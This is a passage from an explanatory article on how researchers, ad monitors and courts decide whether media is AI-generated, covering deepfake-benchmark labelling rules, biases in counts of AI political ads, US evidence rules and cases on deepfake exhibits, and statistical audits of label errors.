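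Chandra and colleagues used a much stricter rule for voice recordings that they could not trace to a source. They labelled such a recording fake only if it had audible signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors also classified it as fake.

Whether a rule requires any sign or all signs to be present can change the results more than the quality of the evidence does. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 items are fake. One sign appears in 60% of the fakes and 5% of the genuine items, and a second appears, independently of the first, in 70% of the fakes and 10% of the genuine items.

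| Rule | Fakes labelled fake | Genuine items labelled fake | Share of "fake" labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either sign is enough | 440 of 500 | 1,378 of 9,500 | 24% |
| Both signs are necessary | 210 of 500 | 48 of 9,500 | 82% |

The first rule catches twice as many fakes, but three quarters of the items it flags are not fake. It works well only if each sign is almost never wrong on its own. Disclaimers and press reports come fairly close to that standard, so Wesleyan's rule is reasonable for them. A coder's suspicion does not come close, which is presumably why the project requires confirmation. The September release does not explain how the team confirms a suspicion or how many ads were listed that way.

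Chandra and colleagues had a good reason to be strict about audio. Listening alone cannot distinguish a cloned voice from a skilled human impersonation, so they also used the detectors. They cite the comedian Jordan Peele's impersonation of Barack Obama, which combined Peele's own voice with AI-manipulated video.

Using detectors to label clips means the labels are no longer independent of the tools the dataset is supposed to test, a limitation that Chandra and colleagues acknowledge. An untraceable fake that fools the commercial detectors cannot enter the set as a fake, so the audio fakes in the set are probably easier for such detectors to catch than those in circulation. If every clip whose label depended on a detector were marked, users could leave those clips out.

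### Judging first, searching afterwards

Lin's team separated what people could see in an image or video from what they could find out about it. They started from a database that already had some labels. Its staff, mostly students, monitor five social media platforms every week through separate Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning accounts, because the platforms may show different fakes to each side. They also follow news coverage and import cases from other collections. Two people code each incident, and a third settles persistent disagreements. By October 2025 the database held 939 images and 502 videos, but many entries had no firm verdict on authenticity.

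For the detector test, the team relabelled a selection in two stages.

1. Ten professional annotators with no deepfake expertise labelled each item real, fake or uncertain. They could use the picture and any context shown with it, such as a username or a caption, but they could not search online, consult fact-checks or run a detector.
2. Researchers who specialise in political deepfakes re-examined every item that fewer than eight of the ten had called fake, and every item that at least one had called real. They used fact-checking sites such as Snopes and AFP Fact Check, their knowledge of the events, and information about who had posted the item.

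With this order, the first labels cannot all come from the same fact-check, so comparing the two stages would show how often outside evidence overturns the judgments people make by looking. It also saves expert time, and a convincing fake is still likely to get at least one "real" vote, which sends it to the experts.

The procedure can mislabel genuine items that look fake. If at least eight annotators call a real but strange photograph fake and the others are uncertain, the experts never see it, and it stays in the set as a fake. This could easily happen with some news photographs, because the instructions told annotators to lean towards "fake" when an event seemed extremely implausible. With only 18 real images in the final set, even two or three such mistakes would matter. Reviewing a random sample of the items that everyone called fake would have been an easy way to check for this.

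Some items have no obvious label even after research, such as real war footage with a caption that puts it in the wrong country, or a genuine news broadcast that shows a deepfake. Lin's team labelled these by the main message of the whole item, which suits a study of political deception, though they concede that their decisions are "not unimpeachable". A detector that examines pixels has no access to the message, so in these cases the label and the detector may disagree and both be right.

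### Where the unclear items go

All three projects leave out unclear items, but the effect depends on when they do it. Lin's team excluded the hardest cases before the annotators started. Of the 939 images in the database, 232 entered the study. All of them stayed in, while the number of videos fell from 179 to 173. According to one passage in the paper, the team took only items that had been verified externally, but according to another, only a modest subset had been verified this way. Either way, about three quarters of the images are missing from the test, probably including most of those that would have divided the annotators.

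Chandra's team instead removed items whose labels it could not settle from trustworthy sources or from the content. To check the remaining labels, the team's lead reviewed a random 10% of the data, excluding items the lead had labelled. The table gives the share of items on which the lead's judgement differed from the original label.

| | Items rechecked | Any difference | Real against fake | One judgement was "unknown" |
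|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 243 | 6.6% | 2.1% | 4.5% |
| Audio | 342 | 7.9% | 0.6% | 7.3% |
| Images | 269 | 9% | 0% | 9% |

The two reviewers never gave opposite verdicts on whether an image was real or fake. They differed over whether to give a verdict at all, so the choice of reviewers affected which images entered the test set more than how those images were labelled. A more cautious team would have produced a smaller and easier set from the same material.

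Chandra and colleagues infer from these figures that a good detector should be able to reach at least 90% accuracy on their data. But as with the coders of social media posts, agreement does not show that the labels are right.

Some of their rules also settle doubtful cases by convention. They labelled face-swaps made after 2023 as fake and left earlier ones unknown, citing research that most face-swaps since 2023 have used AI. This is a reasonable guess for each item, but if the user wants to know whether AI was used, it will mislabel recent swaps made by hand. They also relied mainly on whether the lips matched the sound, and they list confusing dubbed videos with lip-synced ones among their common errors. A dubbed video has a new voice over the original picture, while in a lip-synced video AI has also changed the mouth to fit the new words.

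### The ads that nobody found

Because Wesleyan's team leaves doubtful ads off its list, it presents the total as a minimum. It reported 33 ads on 28 May, 164 on 4 September and 220 in October, when *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026) put spending on them at $137 million. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gives a higher total from after the election. As long as few ads are on the list by mistake, more searching can only raise the figures.

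The share of ads that disclose their use of AI can rise or fall. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that 27% of the 220 ads, or about 59, had a disclaimer. In September the figure was 31%, or 51 of 164. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026), like other coverage, presents the rest as the share of all AI campaign videos without disclosure, but it is the share among the videos that the project found.

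The team searches for disclaimers, so ads that carry one are easier to find. Finding the others depends on somebody noticing the AI-generated content. Rogelberg describes an ad by Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, in which an AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico, writes in a Bible with a crayon. That ad is easy to suspect without a disclaimer, but an AI-generated handshake in place of stock footage could pass unnoticed in hundreds of ads. Franz said in May that "we miss less obvious uses of AI".

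Suppose that in September the team had missed another 164 AI ads, as many as it had found, and that none of them had a disclaimer. The disclosed share would then be 51 of 328, or 16%, about half the published figure. To see what the answer depends on, let $f_D$ be the share of disclosed AI ads that the team finds and $f_U$ the share of undisclosed ones. In October the list had about 59 disclosed ads and 161 undisclosed ones, so

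$$\frac{\text{all disclosed ads}}{\text{all undisclosed ads}} = \frac{59}{161} \times \frac{f_U}{f_D}$$

Only the ratio of the two shares matters. If the team finds half of each kind, the 27% is correct even though the list is missing half the ads. If it finds undisclosed ads half as often as disclosed ones, the true figure is 15%, and if it finds them a quarter as often, 8%. Relying on news reports might have the opposite effect, since journalists write more about deceptive ads than about carefully labelled ones, but this is unlikely to outweigh how much easier it is to find disclosed ads by searching for the disclaimer.

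Mistaken entries matter much less. If 20 of the 161 undisclosed ads contained no AI, removing them would raise the disclosed share only from 27% to about 30%. The mistake would be more serious for the campaigns behind those 20 ads.

The published rates also fall over time, which could suggest that campaigns became less honest.

| Release | Ads on the list | With a disclaimer | Among ads added since the last release |
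|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | 16 (48%) | – |
| 4 September | 164 | 51 (31%) | 35 of 131 (27%) |
| 15 October | 220 | 59 (27%) | 8 of 56 (14%) |

The counts of disclaimers are calculated from the published percentages, so they may be off by one. Campaigns may have disclosed less as the election approached. But Wesleyan Media Project (2026) explained in May that its coding staff had only just begun work, so the first list relied heavily on disclaimers and press reports. Once the staff started viewing ads systematically, they would have found more undisclosed ones, some of them months old, even if no campaign had changed its behaviour. Grouping ads by the month they first aired, and counting each month only after the staff had finished coding it, would help to separate the two explanations. Separating states by their laws would also help, since Greenwood reports that only 30 states require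 a disclaimer.

The spending figures may be less sensitive to missing ads than the ad counts are. In September, Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) reported that undisclosed ads made up 69% of the ads and 78% of the spending, an average of roughly $550,000 per undisclosed ad and $345,000 per disclosed one. If most of the missing ads are cheap ones that ran briefly online, adding them would change the count a lot but the share of spending only a little. Some missing ads could be expensive, though, such as a television ad with one AI-generated background shot.

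The project could estimate the number of missing ads from the overlap between its sources. Suppose journalists had identified 80 undisclosed AI ads, staff had separately identified 100 by viewing ads, and 40 were on both lists. Staff would have found half of the ads that journalists knew about. If they also found half of the rest, there would be about 200 undisclosed ads in all, with about 60 on neither list. The true total would probably be higher, because both groups notice the most blatant fakes first. The calculation requires that staff code the ads before reading the press reports and that the project record every source that identified each ad.

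### Fact-checks and user notes as labels

All three projects depend on work by people outside their teams, including journalists, professional fact-checkers and the X users who write Community Notes. These notes are short corrections that X displays under a post once enough people who usually disagree with each other have rated them helpful. Chandra and colleagues collected posts that note writers had flagged as possibly manipulated, and also used notes to find original material.

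A fact-check has a big advantage over a coder's impression because it normally shows its evidence, which may include the unedited photograph, the full speech or a reply from the person in the picture. A note may link to the same things. Chandra's team used notes mainly as leads and then examined the primary sources, which is much safer than copying the verdict.

A verdict of "false" may also not establish that AI was involved, because it may mean that the event never happened, that the caption gave the wrong date or that somebody edited the picture. When a fact-check does say that AI was involved, its evidence may be a detection tool. In an article about AI ads in the Texas Senate race, PolitiFact discusses an image resembling a female version of Talarico, which Governor Greg Abbott posted. It cites a finding by Google's Gemini that "most or all of this image was edited or generated with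 Google AI". The wording suggests a watermark test, which would be good evidence. But a dataset builder who recorded only "fact-checkers say AI" would make one company's test look like an independent human judgement, and could then use the label to measure that same test's accuracy.

Errors can also spread between projects. Lin's and Chandra's teams both consulted Snopes and AFP Fact Check, the incident database imports cases from PolitiFact and other collections, and Wesleyan's list draws on press reports. If two projects give an item the same label, both may have relied on the same article.

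The larger problem is which items receive a fact-check or a note. Fact-checkers have limited time, so they favour claims that are spreading, and a note needs enough readers to write and rate it. In the incident database, coverage by major news outlets counts as proof that an item is prominent enough to include. A fake that circulates in a family chat group or during a local election is unlikely to meet any of these conditions.

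Topic and language limit the selection further. The incident database covers political material by design, mostly in English and often from the US, and a large share of it shows a few well-known figures. Chandra's collection is broader, with material in 52 languages from 88 websites, but 78.7% of it is in English. A detector's score on either set is therefore a poor guide to how well the detector would handle a forged insurance photograph or a cloned voice speaking Kazakh.

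These sources also contain only fakes that somebody has already doubted. Chandra and colleagues argue that this makes their set unusually hard, because people tend to upload items that they cannot judge for themselves. They are probably right in comparison with older collections, which researchers often assembled by searching for the word "deepfake". But an item enters the set only if somebody doubts it enough to upload it and the labellers find enough evidence to classify it. The set therefore tends to exclude obvious fakes, and it may also miss the most convincing ones, either because nobody suspects them or because the labellers cannot classify them.

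A real photograph enters the incident database only if somebody called it fake, so the 18 real images may be stranger than ordinary pictures. A detector's false-positive rate on them could be useful to a newsroom that deals with disputed pictures, but it would probably be higher than the rate for a platform that scans every upload. Adding ordinary photographs from the same accounts and weeks, each with an original that the team can trace, would give a second rate for such platforms.

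## How courts decide

A judge has to rule on every disputed exhibit, whereas a monitor can leave a doubtful item off its list. The judge rules on a specific claim about the exhibit rather than giving it a general label. The law makes one side responsible for proving that claim and sets how convincing the proof must be. If it remains unclear whether AI made the exhibit, that side loses the point.

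### What each side has to prove

In a US federal court, the party offering an exhibit must first authenticate it. Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that the item is what the party says it is. For a video, the judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find it genuine. If so, the jury sees the video and decides for itself whether it is. Testimony from a witness who recognises the people and the place will often be enough to authenticate it.

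Rule 702, on expert testimony, is stricter. The party calling an expert must convince the judge that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. Each of these must be more likely true than not. The rule has stated this standard explicitly since 2023 because many courts had been leaving questions of reliability to the jury, according to *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). Jesse Furman, a federal judge, chairs the committee, which proposes changes to the evidence rules.

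The table adds the committee's draft Rule 901(c) on deepfakes, which is not in force, and the standard for criminal charges.

| Question | Who has to show it | How convincing the proof must be |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 901(a): is the item what the party says it is? | The party offering it | A reasonable jury could agree |
| Rule 702: is the expert's method reliable? | The party calling the expert | More likely than not |
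| Draft Rule 901(c), first step: did generative AI fabricate the item? | The party challenging it | A reasonable person could agree |
| Draft Rule 901(c), second step: is the item authentic? | The party offering it | More likely than not |
| Criminal charge: did the defendant make an illegal deepfake? | The prosecution | Beyond reasonable doubt |

Suppose a judge has heard all the evidence about a recording and puts the chance that it is genuine at 40%. She would still admit it under Rule 901(a) if a reasonable jury could find it genuine. If the standard were "more likely than not", she would exclude it. Across 100 such recordings, the stricter standard would keep 60 fakes and 40 genuine recordings from juries.

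### Detector scores as evidence

A party who wants to show that an exhibit is fake may ask an expert to present a detector's score. Under Rule 702, the expert must then show that the detector is reliable on this kind of material. A vendor's advertised accuracy is weak evidence of this, because a detector can make far more errors on social media posts than on the data used to tune it, as the audit by Dutta and colleagues showed.

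Rule 702 does not clearly apply when no expert testifies. Furman's example is a witness who "pressed the button" on a facial recognition system without knowing how it works. Somebody who pastes a file into a detection website and prints the result is in the same position. The committee published a draft Rule 707 for comment in August 2025 to close this gap. It would apply the four requirements of Rule 702 to a machine's output if a human witness would need to be an expert to testify to the same thing.

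The committee received 59 written comments by the deadline. Three supported the draft without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad, and some feared the rule would encourage parties to offer AI output without an expert. In May 2026 the committee revised the draft to cover only "artificial intelligence". The new version ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but lets a judge accept other proof, such as convincing validation studies, in exceptional circumstances.

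A detector would fall within the draft's definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions. Under the accompanying note, judges should consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, whether its training data represent the relevant population, and whether independent evaluators have tested it. A detector trained on English that flags most Kazakh prose as AI-generated would fail the first two criteria.

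The revised note also includes a warning to jurors that output is not reliable simply because a machine produced it. The idea goes back to a November 2025 meeting, where the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) tentatively endorsed such an instruction because a machine, unlike a human expert, cannot be cross-examined.

Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate a system's output by showing that the system produces an accurate result. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses a law professor's call to abolish the rule. The committee's draft would keep it but make clear that satisfying it is not enough.

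Requiring an expert would also make it harder for a party to choose whichever detector favours its case. Of the 15 genuine war photographs in NewsGuard's test, between six and ten got an "AI" verdict from at least one of the five tools. A party could submit that verdict and leave out the other four tools' results, but an expert under cross-examination would have to account for them.

These rules mainly limit what jurors see. Under Rule 104(a), the evidence rules, except those on privilege, do not bind a judge who is deciding whether evidence is admissible. She may therefore consider a detector's score in a preliminary ruling even if she would not let the jury hear it.

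### Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield

In September 2025 a California state judge dismissed a lawsuit because the plaintiffs had submitted deepfakes. Judge Victoria Kolakowski identified them by comparing exhibits and making the plaintiffs answer questions under oath.

In March 2025, Ariel and Maridol Mendones asked for judgment without a trial in their lawsuit against the property company Cushman & Wakefield. Their exhibits included two videos, 6A and 6C, that supposedly showed a witness named Geri Haas. According to the order, as quoted by Berman, the judge noticed that the speakers were monotone and lacked facial expression, that their mouth movements did not match the words, and that the video looped. The accent, rhythm, pauses and gestures were also "vastly different" from those in exhibit 36, which appeared to show a real interaction with Haas.

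The comparison with exhibit 36 is better evidence than the list of oddities. A nervous person reading from a script may also sound flat, but exhibit 36 gave the judge a sample of how Haas normally spoke. By itself, though, the comparison shows only that the speaker in the clips wasn't Haas. It doesn't rule out a human impersonator, but the looping video makes one less likely.

At a hearing on 12 June, Maridol Mendones mentioned that some witnesses in the suspect exhibits had died or could not be reached. This made the judge more suspicious. It is weak evidence on its own, since witnesses do die, but it meant the court could not simply call them to testify. On 11 July the judge ordered the plaintiffs to answer questions under oath and explain why she should not end the case.

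Maridol Mendones replied that videos 6A to 6D all involved AI, but said that Haas had provided the testimonial. Her reply is probably the best evidence of how the clips came about, because she conceded the point that most damaged her case. It did not establish who had used the AI, so the judge turned to the metadata. The metadata for exhibit 6A listed an iPhone 6 Plus running iOS 12.5.5, but Apple's own AI features, Apple Intelligence, require an iPhone 15 Pro or later. The judge therefore found the explanation unbelievable.

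The metadata argument proves less than the order suggests. It shows that Apple Intelligence did not make the clip on that phone, but somebody could have used an online video generator on any device, or typed the phone's name into the file afterwards. The judge reasoned "assuming the veracity of the metadata", yet she also suspected that someone had added metadata to the plaintiffs' files later, because it included unusual entries such as a copyright claim. Accurate metadata would suggest that a camera had recorded the clip, which neither side believed by then. The mismatch is a good reason to distrust the file, but it is weak evidence of whether Mendones or Haas was responsible.

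Berman compares the argument to *Rossbach v. Montefiore*, in which an expert testified that the plaintiff's iPhone 5 could not have displayed an emoji in a text message she had submitted. The expert's argument was sounder, because a phone can display an emoji only if its software supports it, but it can store a video generated elsewhere without having any AI software.

The judge found three more exhibits to be fake or altered. In a picture from a Ring doorbell camera, the man was in colour while the background was in black and white. Two screenshots of messages, supposedly from Instagram and Zoom, had the same menu bar. According to eDiscovery Today, she found that the screenshots were products of generative AI "or, at least, were materially altered". She did not have to decide which, because either finding made them false evidence.

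The judge considered other penalties. She found that excluding the fabricated exhibits would be "effectively toothless", because other fakes might get past her or the opposing side, and that referring the plaintiffs for prosecution would be too severe and would not repair the harm. The plaintiffs did not attend the final hearing on 9 September, and she dismissed the case with prejudice, so they cannot bring the same claims again.

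Four other exhibits remained suspicious, but the judge wrote that the court lacked the time, funding and technical expertise to examine them. Exhibit 6B, which Maridol Mendones had said involved AI, is presumably one of the four. A researcher building a data set from court orders should mark such exhibits as undetermined. Treating them as genuine because the judge made no finding would probably mislabel at least one fake.

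### A claim with nothing behind it

In *State v. Amyda*, a defendant in Iowa argued that a video might be a deepfake but offered no evidence. A woman had received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognised her bedroom, her clothing, her body and a distinctive tattoo on the defendant's hand. Police never recovered the device that made the video and could not trace the file's history. The defendant argued that prosecutors could not authenticate the video without a witness to the events or someone who could explain how it was made.

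*Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) reports that the Iowa Supreme Court upheld the conviction on 9 October 2026. Iowa's version of Rule 901 allows authentication through circumstantial evidence, and the woman's detailed testimony was enough to authenticate the video. The defendant also relied on a rule that bars copies when there is a genuine question about the original. His lawyer cited well-known deepfakes but nothing suggesting that anyone had manipulated this video, and the court held that speculation did not raise a genuine question.

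The ruling establishes only that the jury was entitled to see the video, not that the video was authentic. A skilled forger could reproduce a recognisable room and face with a deepfake, so those alone would be weak proof of authenticity. Here a forger would also have had to know what the bedroom and the tattoo on the defendant's hand looked like, and what the woman wore in that room. Few people could have known all of that, so the testimony was stronger evidence than a resemblance alone.

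Canadian judges received similar advice in October 2026, when the Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees federally appointed judges, updated its guidance on AI and digital evidence, according to *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* (Mach, 2026). *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, by the lawyer Kyla Lee (2026), explains that the guidance is not binding and creates no new law. It describes how judges can apply existing principles, such as authentication, chain of custody (the record of who has held an item) and cross-examination.

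The guidance distinguishes the risk that a court will accept a fake from the risk that a party will dismiss genuine evidence as fake. It advises judges not to accept a deepfake claim merely because the technology exists, but also not to dismiss it without consideration. One of its examples is *R. v. Medow*, a 2025 Ontario decision in which the court accepted that deepfakes exist and are improving but rejected unsupported claims that somebody had manipulated police body camera footage.

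The Iowa and Ontario courts each rejected an unsupported claim without needing a new rule. A new rule would matter more when the challenger has some evidence, because Rule 901(a) lets the jury see the exhibit as long as a reasonable jury could still find it genuine.

### The draft rule on deepfakes

The US committee's draft Rule 901(c) is for those cases. An earlier version from November 2024 covered "potentially fabricated or altered electronic evidence", according to *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)*. The version in Furman's report covers only items that generative AI may have fabricated, in whole or in part.

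1. The party challenging an item must present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI fabricated it. Without this, the judge makes no inquiry into fabrication, and the ordinary rules apply.
2. If the challenger succeeds, the party offering the item must convince the judge that it is more likely than not authentic.

The challenger must normally give notice before the trial. A challenger who fails to get an item excluded from evidence may still argue to the jury that it is fake.

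The second step is the main change. At present, a party can answer a credible deepfake challenge with a witness who recognises the people in the video, and the jury will then see it. According to the committee's draft note, this testimony would ordinarily not meet the higher standard, because a witness may honestly mistake a deepfake for a real recording. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts the committee's proposals, told the May 2026 meeting that the draft would change the result of a federal case in Virginia in which a witness's testimony was enough to defeat a credible challenge. The draft would also change the result of a New York appeal in which the court excluded a video and, according to a dissenting judge, made its owner prove that it was not a deepfake.

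How well the draft would work depends largely on how easily a challenger could pass the first step. Furman suggested it might be fairly easy, because a defendant could sign a sworn statement that he was not the person in the video. Capra replied that the judge would still have to find the statement sufficient and that a simple claim would not be enough. If a sworn denial were usually enough, a defendant in Amyda's position could have forced the prosecution to meet the higher standard without any evidence about the file. The woman's detailed testimony might have met that standard anyway, but prosecutors with a weaker witness might have had a genuine video excluded.

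The first step may also be too hard for some honest challengers. Elizabeth Shapiro, who represents the Justice Department on the committee, asked how anyone could show fabrication if AI fakes are undetectable. Capra acknowledged the difficulty but mentioned clues outside the item itself, such as the device it came from and the other files around it. But the party offering the item often controls the device, so the challenger may need a court order to examine it.

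Limiting the rule to generative AI creates another problem, because the challenger must show both that an item is fake and that somebody used AI to make it. The draft would not cover the weeping picture of Levy Armstrong if somebody had painted the tears by hand, although the picture would mislead a jury just as much. One judge asked why the rule should treat AI fakes differently from other forgeries. Capra answered that AI fakes are easier to make and harder to detect, and that a broader rule would disturb settled law on matters such as social media evidence. The distinction makes sense as a way to limit the rule's effects, but it requires judges to decide whether AI made an item, which they could otherwise often avoid.

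### Whether to wait

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) had considered a deepfake amendment at each of the six meetings before its May 2026 meeting, according to that meeting's agenda. In May it again decided not to publish the draft amendment for comment, mainly because it had found few examples of courts dealing with deepfakes.

The Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, surveyed all federal trial judges. Of the 931 who responded (45%), 15 (1.6%) reported having faced a deepfake challenge. The survey shows that few federal judges have had to rule on deepfakes. More deepfakes may have reached their courts, since judges would not report fakes that nobody had challenged. One judge described a defendant who had pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice for fabricating recordings that led to another person's indictment. The fabrication came up only at sentencing.

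The survey also covers only federal trial courts. Furman thought the problem might appear first in state courts, for example in family cases. The Justice Department has been surveying administrative law judges, who decide disputes over government benefits, about fabricated documents such as medical reports. In those cases, fabricated documents may matter more than fabricated videos.

Shapiro argued that judges had handled edited photographs for years under the existing rules. A special rule might encourage deepfake claims, delaying trials and forcing the government to hire experts. Other members pointed out that courts have long dealt with forged signatures, and that people are deterred from submitting fabricated evidence because it is a crime. Deterrence depends on people expecting to be caught, which weakens that argument. One member imagined a defendant playing a fake video of a prosecution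 witness, which prosecutors would see for the first time in court.

The members who wanted to act argued that anyone can now make a convincing recording, and that jurors find it hard to disregard what they have seen and heard. Furman added that state courts often copy the federal rules. Among judges who had never faced a deepfake challenge, 82% said they would require some initial evidence before considering such a challenge, and a narrow majority wanted the rules amended. The draft's first step would therefore mostly codify what judges already intend to do.

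Rebecca Delfino, a law professor, had earlier proposed that judges rather than juries decide whether evidence is authentic. According to Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*, she cited early research showing that jurors cannot really detect deepfakes. But in the study by Wang, Cerrone and Sevier, people with legal training did no better than others. Capra expects judges to improve with experience, but experience may teach them little because they seldom find out whether an exhibit they admitted was fake. The better reason to involve judges is that they can demand the original file, the device or another witness before the trial, while jurors have to decide with whatever the lawyers show them.

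Both sides worry that people will dismiss genuine evidence as fake, which commentators call the "liar's dividend". According to the committee's draft note, judges can already stop lawyers from encouraging such doubts without evidence. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), an appeals court upheld a decision to bar a demonstration of how easy it is to fake a text message, because the defendant had not connected it to his case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a judge overturned a judgment for the defendant after its lawyer argued, without basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

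Those rulings limit what lawyers say, but jurors may become suspicious without any prompting. Participants in the study by Wang, Cerrone and Sevier tended to dismiss genuine video as fabricated, though no lawyer had urged them to. Draft Rule 901(c) would not solve that problem either, because jurors could still doubt a genuine video after the judge admits it. Under the rule, a challenger with a plausible but mistaken case could even keep a genuine video out.

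The committee's compromise is to prepare the text now and hold it until a need is clear. A finished draft shortens only the first stage of the process, because the proposal would still have to go through public comment and several rounds of approval. Furman noted that even if the committee had published the draft in summer 2026, it would not have taken effect until 1 December 2028. If deepfake disputes became common in 2027, federal courts would probably have to use the existing rules for at least two more years.

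The committee planned to test both drafts in front of AI experts and trial lawyers at its autumn meeting, which LexVisio (2026) dates to 15 October, instead of publishing them. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* described the purpose as deciding whether draft Rules 707 and 901(c) were necessary and, if so, how to make them workable. The effort appears to have slowed since then. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project, amid concerns about burdens on litigators and disagreement over how to define AI. The report does not describe a decision to abandon either draft, but new federal rules do not look close.

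### People accused of using AI

In the cases so far, the party offering an exhibit wanted the court to believe it was genuine. When someone is accused of making a deepfake, the prosecution has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the item is fake.

New Hampshire has criminalized the fraudulent use of deepfakes since January 2025. Jaxen Cole was the first person charged under the law. According to The Laconia Daily Sun, the indictments accused him of creating, distributing and presenting an audio likeness of a local police officer on 14 February 2025, and he pleaded not guilty to two charges. A jury acquitted him in September 2026 (Martin, *Jury finds internet personality not guilty on felony deepfake charges*).

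Sandle (2026), in *New Hampshire deepfake acquittal highlights evidentiary gap*, connects the verdict to the difficulty of proving that content is AI-generated. The verdict alone does not support that reading, because jurors do not give reasons and may have doubted something other than the recording's origin. A year earlier, a jury in the same county acquitted Steven Kramer even though he had admitted orchestrating the Biden robocalls.

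The law's definition also depends less on AI than its name suggests. New Hampshire General Court's *Fraudulent Use of Deepfakes* defines a deepfake as media in which somebody has "digitally altered" a person's face, body or voice so that, for example, the person appears to say something they never said. Under that wording, editing a real recording could qualify even without a generative model, while an unedited recording of a human mimic would not. A prosecutor would therefore need to prove more than that the officer never spoke the words, because a mimic could have spoken them. The prosecutor would also need evidence of digital alteration, such as the original recording, the account that generated the voice, or an admission. Cole's acquittal leaves the recording's origin undetermined.

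Students accused of using AI usually have much less protection. A university panel normally hears the case first. It sets its own standard of proof and does not have to apply Rule 702 to a detector's score. If the student sues, an American court will generally consider whether the university followed its own procedures and had a reasonable basis for its finding, rather than decide afresh who wrote the essay. A student can therefore lose despite having written the essay alone, or win with an AI-written one if the university had too little evidence.

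When few students cheat, most flagged essays can be false alarms, as in Schnell's example. If a panel required the university to show that AI use was more likely than not, it would then have to clear every flagged student unless it had other evidence.

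## Measuring how often the labels are wrong

Courts, university panels and most people who label content seldom find out later whether they were right about an item. With enough labels, a team can still estimate how many are wrong without knowing which ones. It can check a random sample against better evidence than the coders had, or infer error rates from how several judges agree and disagree. A "judge" is anything that gives a verdict on an item, such as a coder or a detector.

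### Auditing a sample of each label

Suppose a team has labelled 1,000 items, 100 as AI-generated and 900 as human-made. It draws 50 items at random from each group and looks for evidence that the coders did not have, such as original files, draft histories or replies from the people who made the items. It finds that 45 of the 50 "AI" labels are right and that two of the 50 items labelled "human" are AI-generated.

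The audit covered half of the "AI" items but only one in 18 of the "human" ones, so each audited "AI" item represents two items in the collection and each audited "human" item 18. Adding up the audited items without accounting for this gives the wrong error rate.

| | Labelled AI | Labelled human | Share labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI items in the audit | 45 | 2 | 96% |
| Human items in the audit | 5 | 48 | 91% |
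| AI items in the whole collection, estimated | 90 | 36 | 71% |
| Human items in the whole collection, estimated | 10 | 864 | 99% |

The coders seemed to miss about one AI item in 25, but they really missed more than one in four. In general, let $w_A$ and $w_H$ be the shares of the collection labelled AI and human, and let $a_A$ and $a_H$ be the shares of audited items in each group that prove to be AI-generated. Then

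$$Se = \frac{w_A a_A}{w_A a_A + w_H a_H}, \qquad Sp = \frac{w_H (1-a_H)}{w_H (1-a_H) + w_A (1-a_A)}$$

Statisticians call the distortion in the unweighted figures verification bias, and they call the weighting the Begg and Greenes correction. Medical researchers often need it because doctors rarely take biopsies from people whose tests look normal. Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022) explain in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* that counting only the verified patients makes a test's sensitivity look too high and its specificity too low, as in the example above.

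The correction can do little without an audit of the negatives, as Day and colleagues' own data show. In their study of three screening tests for prostate cancer, 221 men tested negative on all three, and only one of them had a biopsy, because a computer program had spotted something in his scan. The correction assumes that the unverified men resemble the verified ones, so if that biopsy had found cancer, the formula would have assigned cancer to the other 220 as well. The correction raised the specificity of every test and left the sensitivities much the same, but the corrected sensitivities depend on that one man's biopsy. They recommend verifying a random share of the negatives.

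A monitor that rechecks only the ads it flagged as AI can remove false positives, but it can't measure how many AI ads it missed. In *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories*, Al Mujahid, Chatterjee and Imran (2026) searched software projects for comments crediting an AI tool. They discarded 173 false matches while collecting 500 valid examples, so roughly a quarter of the matches they read were wrong. Some of the false matches were by a programmer whose first name was Claude. Their check doesn't measure how many AI-assisted passages the search missed.

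### How many items to audit

The 71% estimate in the example depends on the auditors finding two missed items. Finding one would have given 83%, and finding three would have given 63%. Two in 50 is compatible with a true rate between 0.5% and 14%, so the sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 95%. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, a simulation study, gives the same warning about medical tests that miss few cases.

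More audits of "AI" labels would barely help. If the team instead audited 200 items labeled "human" and found that eight were AI-generated, the estimate would still be 71%, but the plausible range would narrow to about 56% to 85%. When AI items are rare, most of the auditing effort should therefore go to "human" labels, even though checking them feels unproductive because nearly all are right.

Auditors can also concentrate on the labels most likely to be wrong. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) tested this on 50,000 images of everyday objects and animals, each with one annotator's label and opinions from two others. It sorted the images into 40 groups by label and by whether the other annotators supported that label. It also updated the margin of error during the audit, so an auditor could stop once the margin was small enough. For AI content, a team could group items by whether the coders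 originally agreed, then weight each group's error rate by its share of all the items. The team would still have to sample the items on which everyone agreed, because the most convincing fakes are probably among them.

### When the audit itself is unreliable

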